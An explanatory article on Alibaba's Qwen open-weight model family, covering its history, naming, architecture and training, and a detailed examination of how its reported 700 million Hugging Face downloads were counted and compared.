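# The Qwen model lineup and its 700 million downloads

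## What Qwen is and how it began

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which launched the first of them in April 2023. Most are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own hardware, though Alibaba does not release the training data. The core of the family is a series of large language models, which read and write text, and Alibaba has added models for code, mathematics, images, audio and video. By January 2026, people and automated systems had downloaded Qwen models 700 million times from the website Hugging Face, more than any other family of open models.

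Qwen is short for Tongyi Qianwen, the product's Chinese name. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) translates Qianwen as "thousands of prompts" and gives /kwɛn/ as one pronunciation of Qwen.

Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba Group's computing business since 2009, rents servers, storage and software to other companies and sells access to Qwen models in much the same way. The researchers who build the models sign their papers as the Qwen Team, Alibaba Group. According to Jiang's *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services*, Alibaba's in-house research division, Damo Academy, produced the first model, and Alibaba Cloud launched it.

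The Qwen team publishes its weights on two sites, the Hugging Face Hub and ModelScope. The Hub, run by the US company Hugging Face, is a public library of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face says it holds millions of models. ModelScope is Alibaba's own platform, which opened in November 2022 with just over 300 models (Alibaba, 2022). By April 2023 it had 800 models and more than a million active users, according to Alibaba (2023). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) put it at over 70,000 models and 16 million users by mid-2025. Hugging Face's download counts exclude downloads from ModelScope.

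### Reading a model's name

Qwen model names are long but regular, and they contain most of the vocabulary a reader needs. Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation page gives the order used since the third generation as generation, size, type and date. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507-FP8, for example, Qwen3 is the generation, 30B-A3B is the size, Instruct is the type and 2507 is the date. FP8 is an extra suffix for a compressed copy.

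"30B" means the model has about 30 billion parameters in total. The Qwen team gives the figure as 30.5 billion on the model's card, the page that accompanies the files.

"A3B" means that only about 3 billion of those are active at a time (3.3 billion, to be exact). A dense model uses all its parameters for every piece of text it processes. This one is a mixture-of-experts model, or MoE: it contains many small networks, called experts, and uses a few of them at each step. Here there are 128 experts to choose from, and a gating network picks 8. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, write the rule for an earlier Qwen model of this kind as

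p = softmax(G(x)),  y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest pᵢ

where x is the model's internal representation of the current piece of text, G(x) is the gate's score for each expert, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Eight experts out of 128 is a sixteenth, yet 3.3 billion is about a ninth of 30.5 billion. The difference comes from the parts of the network that every piece of text passes through, such as the attention layers, where the model relates each piece to the ones before it. An MoE model saves computation this way. It does not save memory, since the computer still has to hold all 30.5 billion parameters.

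The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". One token covers roughly three or four characters of English, or a little over one and a half of Chinese. This model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once, is 262,144, or roughly 800,000 to a million characters of English.

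"Instruct" is the type. Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into an instruct model, the kind that answers questions. A name can instead include "Base", for the model before that further training, or "Thinking", for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3 models with no type in the name can answer with or without written reasoning. That hybrid was the original design of April 2025. In July 2025 the Qwen team partly retreated from it, citing input from the community, and brought back separate Instruct-only and Thinking-only models, labeled "2507".

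The remaining term, "FP8", refers to a form of quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. The original files use 16 bits per parameter and this copy uses 8, so the weights should shrink from about 61 gigabytes to about 31. The compressed copy has its own Hugging Face page and download counter, which has shown 509,549 downloads in a month. One trained model can therefore add to the family's total under several names.

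### A closed service, then open weights

Alibaba announced the first Qwen model, Tongyi Qianwen, on 11 April 2023, weeks after its rival Baidu had presented a chatbot. Customers could not download the model. Alibaba offered it as a beta test to businesses in China, and developers there could apply for access through an API, which let their software send requests to the model on Alibaba's servers. The company planned to build the model into its own products, beginning with the workplace app DingTalk and the smart-speaker line Tmall Genie. It also offered to fine-tune the model for clients in Alibaba's cloud by training it further on their own data.

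Alibaba released the first Qwen weights in early August 2023, for a base model, Qwen-7B, and its conversational version, Qwen-7B-Chat. TechNode (2023) described them as smaller versions of Tongyi Qianwen, free for researchers and for all but the largest companies. According to *Alibaba doubles down on LLM race* (Fan, 2023), no big Chinese technology company had opened its language model before. Three weeks later Alibaba released two models that could also read images, both built on Qwen-7B (Fortune, 2023).

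Alibaba opened its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot to the public in China on 13 September. Reuters' *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to the public* (2023) described the launch as a sign of regulatory approval. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) confirmed from the cloud unit's statement that registration with the authorities came first. For about six weeks before the launch, programmers abroad could run a small Qwen model at home, while ordinary users in China could not yet use the full one.

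A 14B model came out with the technical report in September. According to the Qwen team's release log, Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B followed on 30 November, on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. Alibaba Cloud presented Qwen-72B to the press the next day (Fan, 2023, *Alibaba unveils new Tongyi Qianwen AI language model*), which is why many accounts date it to December. The company said Qwen-72B outperformed the other major open models on ten benchmarks, and it also released an audio model, Qwen-Audio. Within four months, the largest downloadable text model was forty times the size of the smallest. At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest needs under 4 gigabytes of memory and the largest about 144, more than a single data-centre chip of the time could hold.

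### What the first models took from Llama

Qwen is often called "based on Llama", which is true of its architecture but not its weights. Llama is the open-weight model family that Meta began releasing in February 2023. An architecture specifies which calculations a network performs, in what order, and how wide each layer is. The weights are the numbers set during training.

Bai and colleagues adopted Llama's approach openly, calling Llama "widely regarded as the top open-source LLM". They then list their design choices:

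- **Two embedding tables.** One table turns incoming tokens into lists of numbers, and another turns the network's final output into a score for each possible next token. Some models share a single table to save memory. Qwen keeps two, because early experiments favoured it. In the 14B model each table holds roughly 780 million parameters (152,000 tokens times 5,120 numbers).
- **Rotary position embeddings.** The model registers word order by rotating these lists of numbers through angles that depend on position. The team stored the rotation frequencies at 32-bit precision, at some cost in efficiency.
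- **Biases in attention only.** A bias is a constant added to a layer's output. The team removed biases from most layers but added them where attention computes its queries, keys and values, to help with texts longer than those seen in training.
- **RMSNorm before each block.** This is a cheap way of rescaling numbers so that training stays stable.
- **SwiGLU activation.** The team used this function in the feed-forward layers and narrowed those layers from 4 times to 8/3 times the model's width.

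All of these modifications, as Bai and colleagues call them, are changes to the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models. Llama already had rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and SwiGLU. The attention biases are the clearest change from Llama on the list.

The Qwen team built its tokenizer from cl100k, the vocabulary OpenAI made for its GPT models. The team added common Chinese characters and words, along with pieces of other languages, bringing the vocabulary to about 152,000 tokens. It also split numbers into single digits, following Meta's Llama. A vocabulary that covers a language well encodes the same text in fewer tokens, which makes the model cheaper to run in that language.

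Alibaba trained the models itself. The team assembled up to 3 trillion tokens of web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese, removed duplicates, and filtered the rest with rules and scoring models. It trained the 1.8B model on 2.2 trillion tokens, the 7B on 2.4 trillion and the 14B on 3 trillion, using sequences of only 2,048 tokens. To handle longer texts without further training, the team adjusted the position calculation when the models were run.

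Qwen-14B performed well for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it scored 66.3, against 55.0 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 69.8 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese, it beat the larger Llama 2 by 72.1 to 50.1. Qwen-14B still trailed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In late 2023, a developer who wanted a small model had an obvious reason to choose Qwen over Llama for work in Chinese, and a fair reason to choose it for work in English.

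### Qwen1.5 and Qwen2

In February 2024 the team released Qwen1.5, which Alibaba Cloud's *About Qwen* calls the beta version of Qwen2. Qwen1.5 extended the range down to 0.5B and gave every size a context window of 32,768 tokens. Qwen2 followed in June 2024, with four dense models and one MoE model, Qwen2-57B-A14B. Yang and colleagues intended the two smallest, 0.5B and 1.5B, for phones, earphones and smart glasses.

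Much of the new engineering went into handling long texts. As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With long texts, these can fill a chip's memory. Qwen2 uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads (parallel units that each draw information from earlier tokens) share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2-72B, 64 heads share 8 sets, which take up an eighth of the memory that separate sets for each head would need. The team also lengthened the training texts from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens in the last phase of pretraining. Two other techniques, one that splits long inputs into chunks and one that rescales attention, let the models process up to 131,072 tokens.

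The training data grew from 3 trillion tokens in Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion, with more code, more mathematics and about 30 languages. Earlier Qwen models helped produce it by filtering out poor text and writing new text. The team also tried a looser quality threshold, which yielded 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. The team therefore used the larger set only for the 0.5B model and trained the bigger dense models on the 7 trillion tokens.

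The team built the MoE model from Qwen2-7B, which took less training than starting from scratch. They made many copies of Qwen2-7B's feed-forward layers, shuffled the parameters within each copy, cut the copies into small experts, and reset half of each expert's parameters to random values so that the experts would diverge. They then trained the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

The base model Qwen2-72B scored 84.2 on MMLU, more than 14 points above the score Bai and colleagues had reported for the largest Llama 2 model nine months earlier. By then Meta had also released Llama 3, which Yang and colleagues described at the start of their report as the leading open-weight series.

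### The family to the end of 2025

After 2023, the team continued to release a new generation of text models every three to seven months and then build specialised models on top of it. The table lists the main open-weight series and leaves out the models that Alibaba offered only through its own services. The Qwen3 sizes come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Series | Released | Kind | Sizes |
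|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Aug.–Nov. 2023 | Text | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B |
| Qwen-VL | Aug. 2023 | Images and text | One size, built on Qwen-7B |
| Qwen-Audio | Nov. 2023 | Audio and text | One size, built on Qwen-7B |
| Qwen1.5 | Feb.–Apr. 2024 | Text | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B, 110B, MoE-A2.7B |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | Text | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B, 57B-A14B |
| Qwen2-Math | Aug. 2024 | Mathematics | 1.5B, 7B, 72B |
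| Qwen2-Audio | Aug. 2024 | Audio and text | 7B |
| Qwen2-VL | Aug.–Sept. 2024 | Images, video and text | 2B, 7B, 72B |
| Qwen2.5 | Sept. 2024 | Text | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Sept. 2024 | Mathematics | 1.5B, 7B, 72B |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Sept.–Nov. 2024 | Code | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B |
| QwQ | Nov. 2024 (preview), Mar. 2025 | Reasoning | 32B |
| QVQ | Dec. 2024 | Reasoning about images | 72B |
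| Qwen2.5-VL | Jan.–Mar. 2025 | Images, video and text | 3B, 7B, 32B, 72B |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Mar.–Apr. 2025 | Text, images, audio and video | 3B, 7B |
| Qwen3 | Apr. 2025, partly updated July | Text | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Code | 30B-A3B, 480B-A35B |
| Qwen3-Next | Sept. 2025 | Text | 80B-A3B |
| Qwen3-Omni | Sept. 2025 | Text, images, audio and video | 30B-A3B |
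| Qwen3-VL | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Images, video and text | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |

The newest generation, Qwen4, began on 16 November 2026 with the flagship Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In early December, Alibaba added a downloadable model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

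## How the 700 million downloads were counted

Lahiri (2026) reported the 700 million figure on 12 January 2026 in *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm*, alongside research that the consultancy AIBase had published three days earlier from Hugging Face data. The next day, China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), credited the figure to the Qwen team itself in *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads*.

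The 700 million figure came with claims that Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in total downloads by October 2025 and that in December it had more downloads than the next eight developers combined. Xinhua listed those developers as Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lahiri called the December number an estimate, but Xinhua reported it without that qualification.

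Some coverage mistook downloads for users, as in MEXC's headline *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, so 700 million downloads can hardly mean 700 million people.

### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for one "query file" per model. By default this is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. A language model usually comes as several files, including the weights, which are often split into pieces, and smaller files for the settings and the tokenizer. If every file counted, a large model would collect dozens of downloads each time someone fetched it. Under the default rule, fetching only the config.json of Qwen3-30B-A3B adds one download, the same as fetching all 61 gigabytes of the model.

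Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which retrieve the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about it, such as its size. Software that keeps models in a local cache often sends a HEAD request to check that its copy is current. A server that restarts ten times a day can therefore add ten downloads a day without fetching the weights again.

GGUF, a single-file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, has a separate rule under which each file downloaded counts. A page may offer one model at several levels of compression, so downloading everything on the page counts several times, although most people take just one file.

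None of these figures measures how many people use Qwen. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an organisation on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy an add-on that provides anonymised logs of every request for its own models. The logs separate HEAD from GET requests, so Alibaba could in principle use them to work out how much of Qwen's traffic transferred any model weights. Outsiders see only the public totals. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users discuss all-time counts that fell from one day to the next. A true running total cannot fall, so Hugging Face may be revising the counts.

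### The ATOM Report's method

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed public record to compare with the January claims. Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand work at Interconnects AI, which publishes a newsletter on open models. Their ATOM Project argues for more investment in American open models, and a wide Chinese lead supports that argument. They publish the list of models they track, but Hugging Face gave them much of the older download data privately.

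The list has about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. To qualify, a model must accept text, with or without images or audio, and produce text. This includes Qwen's vision-language models but excludes embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search) and image generators. Alibaba publishes both excluded types under the Qwen name, so the report's Qwen total is lower than the total for the whole account.

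Hugging Face supplied historical download figures from November 2023 to 10 July 2025 for six organisations: Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since early July 2025, Lambert and Brand have run their own program, which records the running download total of every public model once a day.

They cleaned the older part with an outlier filter. Sort a model's daily download counts from lowest to highest, and let Q1 be the value a quarter of the way up and Q3 the value three quarters of the way up. In the usual form of the rule, with their multiplier of 2.5, a day is suspiciously high if

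daily count > Q3 + 2.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

For a model with a Q1 of 10,000 and a Q3 of 14,000, the limit would be 24,000. A day with 200,000 downloads would exceed that limit, but a test system that loads the model a thousand times every day would go undetected because its steady traffic becomes part of the normal range.

From August 2025 onward, just as Qwen's growth accelerated, Lambert and Brand stopped filtering and added each month's new downloads to the filtered total. A total labelled with a month runs only to the end of the month before, so "March 2026" means through February.

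### Checking the January claims

Lambert and Brand's figures support Xinhua's claim that Qwen had overtaken Llama by October. They put the crossover in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads for Qwen and 323.7 million for Llama. By their labelling rule, Qwen was already ahead at the end of August.

Qwen's 87.5 million downloads in December did exceed the 61.3 million of the eight named rivals combined, but the list of rivals leaves out Google, whose Gemma models Lambert and Brand also track. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Google's total may include more than Gemma, but it makes it hard to believe that the eight named rivals were the next eight after Qwen. Google would have needed 26.2 million Gemma downloads in December to bring the rivals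 level with Qwen, and the ATOM Report has no monthly figure for Gemma. In January, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* made the stronger claim that Qwen had beaten every other organisation it tracked combined. That ought to include Google, but the published numbers cover only the eight.

For the 700 million itself, Lambert and Brand give no total at the start of January, but their other figures allow an estimate. Qwen had 942.1 million downloads through February 2026, of which 153.6 million came in February. They publish no figure for January. If January matched December, then

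942.1 − 153.6 − 87.5 = 701.0 million

is the total on 1 January. If January instead fell midway between December and February, at about 121 million, the total on 1 January was about 668 million, and Qwen passed 700 million around 9 January. Either way the claim was about right when AIBase published.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two sources may not be independent. Interconnects posted its charts two days before AIBase published. The charts came from the same tracking project, which then covered 1,152 models and named the same eight rivals as Xinhua's list. AIBase may have taken its numbers from those charts. The estimate shows that the 700 million figure fits the ATOM data, but that may only be because the figure came from them.

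About 376 million of Qwen's estimated 701 million downloads, or 54%, came from September to December 2025, roughly 94 million a month. All Chinese models together had 97 million downloads at the end of February 2025, so Qwen must have gained at least 228 million from March to August, or at least 38 million a month. The monthly rate may have more than doubled in the same period that Lambert and Brand stopped filtering, and some of that increase may come from the change of method.

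Llama offers a rough control, since it went through the same change. It gained at least 24 million downloads a month in the six months to August 2025 and about 25 million a month in the six months after. If switching off the filter had inflated all download counts, Llama's should have jumped too, unless a real decline cancelled the effect. Qwen's traffic may also have more spikes than Llama's. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Qwen's acceleration came from an actual increase in requests. Lambert and Brand connect the acceleration with the models that the Qwen team updated in July 2025.

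### Why other totals are higher

*Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, December 2025) reported that the Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B parameters had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. That one-year total for a few models from one generation exceeds the 700 million for the entire family since 2023.

The counts for Llama differ too. Praas and colleagues report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, while Lambert and Brand report 476.0 million for all Llama models through February 2026. Because the gap appears for both families, it probably comes from how the downloads were counted. Praas and colleagues used raw public data, which included repeat downloads, whereas the ATOM series had its spikes removed for the first half of 2025.

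If the small Qwen2.5 models alone had 750 million raw downloads, the raw total for the whole family in January must have been well above 700 million. The 700 million was therefore probably a filtered count, which again suggests that it came from the ATOM data. On 22 January, nine days after Xinhua's story, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported a count of over one billion, which it attributed to Hugging Face. It did not explain the difference. At the rates above, Qwen would not have gained 300 million downloads in nine days, but the higher figure could be an unfiltered count.

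Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads for the year so far in its State of Open Models report of 14 August 2026, or 2,061 million with every repository included, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* gives the period as the first seven months of the year. That averages 292 million a month, nearly twice what Lambert and Brand recorded for February. Some of the difference must be growth and some may come from counting a wider selection of models, but the published figures don't separate the two.

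Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads at about the same time, in an emailed statement. Rai described these as downloads "in the past six months", but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint from China Daily, gives the figure as the cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. eWeek also calls it cumulative. The cumulative reading is more plausible, because 3 billion in six months would be 500 million a month, far above the rate on Hugging Face. Adding the 700 million from before 2026 to Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives about 2.75 billion, close to Alibaba's number.

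The sum leaves only about 250 million of the 3 billion for ModelScope, every other platform and the first half of August. If the count starts from KrASIA's figure of one billion, Hugging Face alone would account for the whole 3 billion. Alibaba may have counted conservatively, or ModelScope may add fewer downloads than expected for a site with millions of users. The 3 billion and Hugging Face's figure cover different periods and different sites, so the gap between them is not evidence of exaggeration, although TNW treats the larger number as an inflated version of the smaller.

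### Which models make up the total

Neither Xinhua nor Lahiri broke the 700 million down by model. The closest breakdown is in an appendix to the ATOM Report, which ranks the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026. Of the 70 models, 27 are Qwen's, with about 1,317 million downloads in total. The table below adds up the Qwen entries, leaving out a Qwen-based model published by DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts models are classed by total size.

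| Size class | Qwen models listed | Downloads (millions) | Share | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 4 | 185.9 | 14% | Qwen3-0.6B (108.0) |
| 1–5B | 7 | 681.4 | 52% | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8) |
| 7–9B | 4 | 291.6 | 22% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8) |
| 10–50B | 4 | 111.0 | 8% | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6) |
| 50–100B | 3 | 28.1 | 2% | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3) |
| 100–250B | 4 | 15.4 | 1% | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4) |
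| Over 250B | 1 | 3.8 | 0.3% | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8) |

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for 88% of these downloads. By generation, 53% went to Qwen2.5 and 45% to Qwen3, including the coding and vision models built on each. Vision models make up 30% of the downloads, and the most downloaded model accepts images as well as text. Five models account for more than half of the downloads.

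The rankings include nearly five months of heavy downloading after January, so they don't show how the 700 million downloads were divided among models at that time. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, at the top of the list, came out only in the autumn of 2025. The rankings also cover only the top ten in each class and list official copies in other formats separately. The appendix lists 3.8 million downloads for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, while another table in the report, which combines the official formats, lists 6.4 million after 90 days.

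An estimate from closer to January gives small models a lower share. Lambert and Brand find that models under 10B account for about 75% of all the downloads they track, and that Qwen has 44% of those. They tracked 2.04 billion downloads through February 2026, so Qwen's small models had roughly 670 million, or 71% of Qwen's 942.1 million. The true share in January was probably close to that. Interconnects reported that in December alone, five Qwen3 models of 8B or less had more downloads than OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

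Small models collect more downloads whoever makes them. Lambert and Brand say that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many as a 400B model, because it is cheaper to run and easier to put into automated tests. To compare models of different sizes they devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-placed model in the same size class b had at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that tenth-placed model had. After 60 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and a score of 4.1, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million and a score of 13.7. GPT-OSS 120B scored much higher because the tenth-placed model in its size class had far fewer downloads at that age. Qwen's best launch by this measure was the mid-sized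 Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 8.8 after 60 days, so the family's popularity does not come entirely from tiny models.

### Automated traffic, copies and caches

Developers of AI software run automated tests whenever they change their code. To test whether the software can load a certain kind of model, they use a small model of that kind. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) documents one case, in which the tests for vLLM, a program for running models on servers, automatically download OPT-125M, an old and very small model from Meta that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

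Qwen3-0.6B, with 108 million downloads, is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. Lambert and Brand accept that tests, bots and repeated fetches inflate the counts for small models. They suspect the effect is stronger for models with unusual architectures, but do not estimate its size. Hugging Face also says that automated systems inflate the numbers, but maintains that the trend towards small models is real. Praas and colleagues mention that users could also download a model repeatedly to push up its count, though they do not accuse Alibaba of doing this.

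Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day, which removed most repeat downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Qwen's account came fourth with 4.6% of downloads, behind LM Studio's community account (16.4%), DeepSeek (9.6%) and Comfy (5.4%), which publishes files for image-generation software.

Deduplication had just as large an effect on countries' shares. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that China had 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9% in the public data for popular new models. In the deduplicated data, China had 17.1% and the United States 15.8%, which reduced China's lead from 16.3 percentage points to 1.3. The two sets may not cover exactly the same models and dates, but dates can't easily explain a difference this large.

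This is the best evidence against reading 700 million as a measure of popularity, but it has limits. It covers every kind of model on the site, including image generators, so Qwen could be fourth there and still first among language models. It stops in August 2025, and more than half of the 700 million downloads came later. It also counts each download under the account that hosts the file. The community account of LM Studio, an app for running models on a personal computer, republishes other developers' models, including Qwen's, in formats that suit the app. One converted copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, made for a different program, had 0.9% of all downloads in the period, a fifth of the share of Qwen's whole account.

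Copies like these and the missing ModelScope downloads are two reasons to think that 700 million is too low. A company can also download a model once and run it on a thousand servers for a year, and Hugging Face will record a single download. Cloud providers that keep their own copies lower the count in the same way. People who use Qwen through Alibaba's paid service aren't counted at all.

These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different models. Automated tests mostly inflate the counts of small models, while caching hides use of the models companies deploy, which are often larger. Praas and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, does much better when repeat downloads are removed. Qwen's total consists mainly of small models, so it is more exposed to inflation than DeepSeek's. The comparison with Llama is fairer, because Llama's most popular models are also small.

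### Tokens processed on OpenRouter

Another way to measure use is to count the text that models process. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, records the number of tokens each model processes. It gave Lambert and Brand figures for each month's ten most used open models.

These token figures agree with the downloads when China is compared with the United States, but not when Qwen is compared with DeepSeek, although Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. The Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. That January, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens and the electronics company Xiaomi had 27.2%. Lambert and Brand give no separate share for Qwen, but these numbers leave at most 14.4% for all the other Chinese developers together. Qwen had 46%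 of all the downloads they tracked through February.

OpenRouter is a poor sample, however. A top-ten list favours a developer with one or two very popular models over one whose users are spread across dozens, as Qwen's are. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the service as a measure because it has a limited range of models and users and leans towards models that lack an API elsewhere. Alibaba sells access to Qwen on its own cloud. OpenRouter also doesn't record the use of models that people run on their own computers, such as a 4B model on a laptop. Its shares change quickly too. Xiaomi's 27.2% came from a model it had released only in December.

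## Qwen2.5: seven sizes of text model

More than half of the Qwen downloads in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 ranking were of Qwen2.5, a generation then twenty months old. Alibaba Cloud released it on 19 September 2024 at Apsara, its yearly conference in Hangzhou, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Qwen2.5, Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Enhancements at 2024 Apsara Conference* (2024). Lambert and Brand call the release pivotal because developers who had been adapting models from Meta and Mistral began to adapt Qwen instead.

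The text models come in seven sizes. Four of them (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 72B) carried over from Qwen2. The Qwen team says it added the other three because users wanted a 3B model for mobile apps and something between 10B and 30B for commercial products.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Query heads / key-value heads | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 billion | 24 | 14 / 2 | 32,768 |
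| 1.5B | 1.54 billion | 28 | 12 / 2 | 32,768 |
| 3B | 3.09 billion | 36 | 16 / 2 | 32,768 |
| 7B | 7.61 billion | 28 | 28 / 4 | 131,072 |
| 14B | 14.7 billion | 48 | 40 / 8 | 131,072 |
| 32B | 32.5 billion | 64 | 40 / 8 | 131,072 |
| 72B | 72.7 billion | 80 | 64 / 8 | 131,072 |

All seven are dense models, and all but the 3B and 72B have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### How the models process text

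The design differs little from Qwen2's. In the 7B model, it works as follows:

1. The tokenizer splits the text. Its vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, a method that starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The result is 151,643 ordinary tokens, and because any text is a string of bytes, the tokenizer can encode all of it. Another 22 control tokens, up from 3 in Qwen2, mark such things as the start of a user's message or a call to an outside tool.
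2. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 3,584 numbers.
3. In each of the 28 layers, 28 attention heads compare a query from the current token with the keys of the tokens before it. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value the head adds to its result. With grouped-query attention, as in Qwen2, the model stores 4 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 28.
4. Before each comparison, the model applies rotary position embeddings to the query and the key.
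5. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, an output table gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next.

The rotation in step 4 works on pairs of numbers. For a token at position m, the model turns pair i through the angle

m × b^(−2i/d)

where d is the width of a head (128 here) and b is a constant called the base. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the distance m − n affects the result, so the model can learn what "three tokens back" means wherever it occurs. As with Qwen2, the team lengthened the training texts in the last phase of pretraining, and it raised b from 10,000 to 1,000,000 at the same time. With the smaller base, the slowest pair completes a full turn in about 54,000 tokens. With the larger one it takes about 5 million, so positions in a long text stay easier to tell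 apart.

Qwen's documentation gives a default context limit of 32,768 tokens. Reaching the 131,072 tokens in the table requires adding a setting to the model's config.json file that turns on YaRN, a method that rescales the rotations to stretch the context window fourfold.

The smaller models also differ from the first Qwen, which used separate input and output tables. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models use one table for both. In the 0.5B model, that table holds about 130 million of the 490 million parameters, so a second copy would have made the model more than a quarter larger.

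### From 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens

The team expanded the training data from 7 trillion tokens to as many as 18 trillion. Lowering the quality threshold had not helped with Qwen2, so the team needed more good text.

The team used instruct models from the previous generation, Qwen2, to score candidate training documents on several aspects of quality, and kept the better ones. It added the datasets it had built for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, the coding and mathematics versions. It also used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct to generate new training text on mathematics, code and factual subjects, then discarded the weaker output using reward models, which are trained to score answers.

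The team also used Qwen2 models to sort the documents by subject and found far too much online shopping, social media and entertainment, much of it repetitive or generated from templates. It changed the mixture to include less of that material and more science, technology and academic writing. The team hasn't published the proportions, so nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the process or measure how much each change contributed.

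Larger runs also leave less room for trial and error. To choose the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update), the team first trained many smaller models, from 44 million to 14 billion parameters, on up to 600 billion tokens. It then fitted rules for how the best settings change with model size and the amount of data.

### Instruction training and reinforcement learning

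To turn the base models into instruct versions, the team first trained them on more than a million examples of requests paired with good responses.

Many of these examples came with a way to check them. For coding, the team ran the responses against tests in nearly 40 programming languages. For instruction following, a model wrote an instruction and a short program to check whether a response followed it, and only responses that passed went into the training set. Long answers are scarce in ordinary chat data, so the team took long documents from the pretraining collection and had a model write a request that each might answer. Qwen2.5 can produce about 8,000 tokens in one response, up from about 1,000 for Qwen2.

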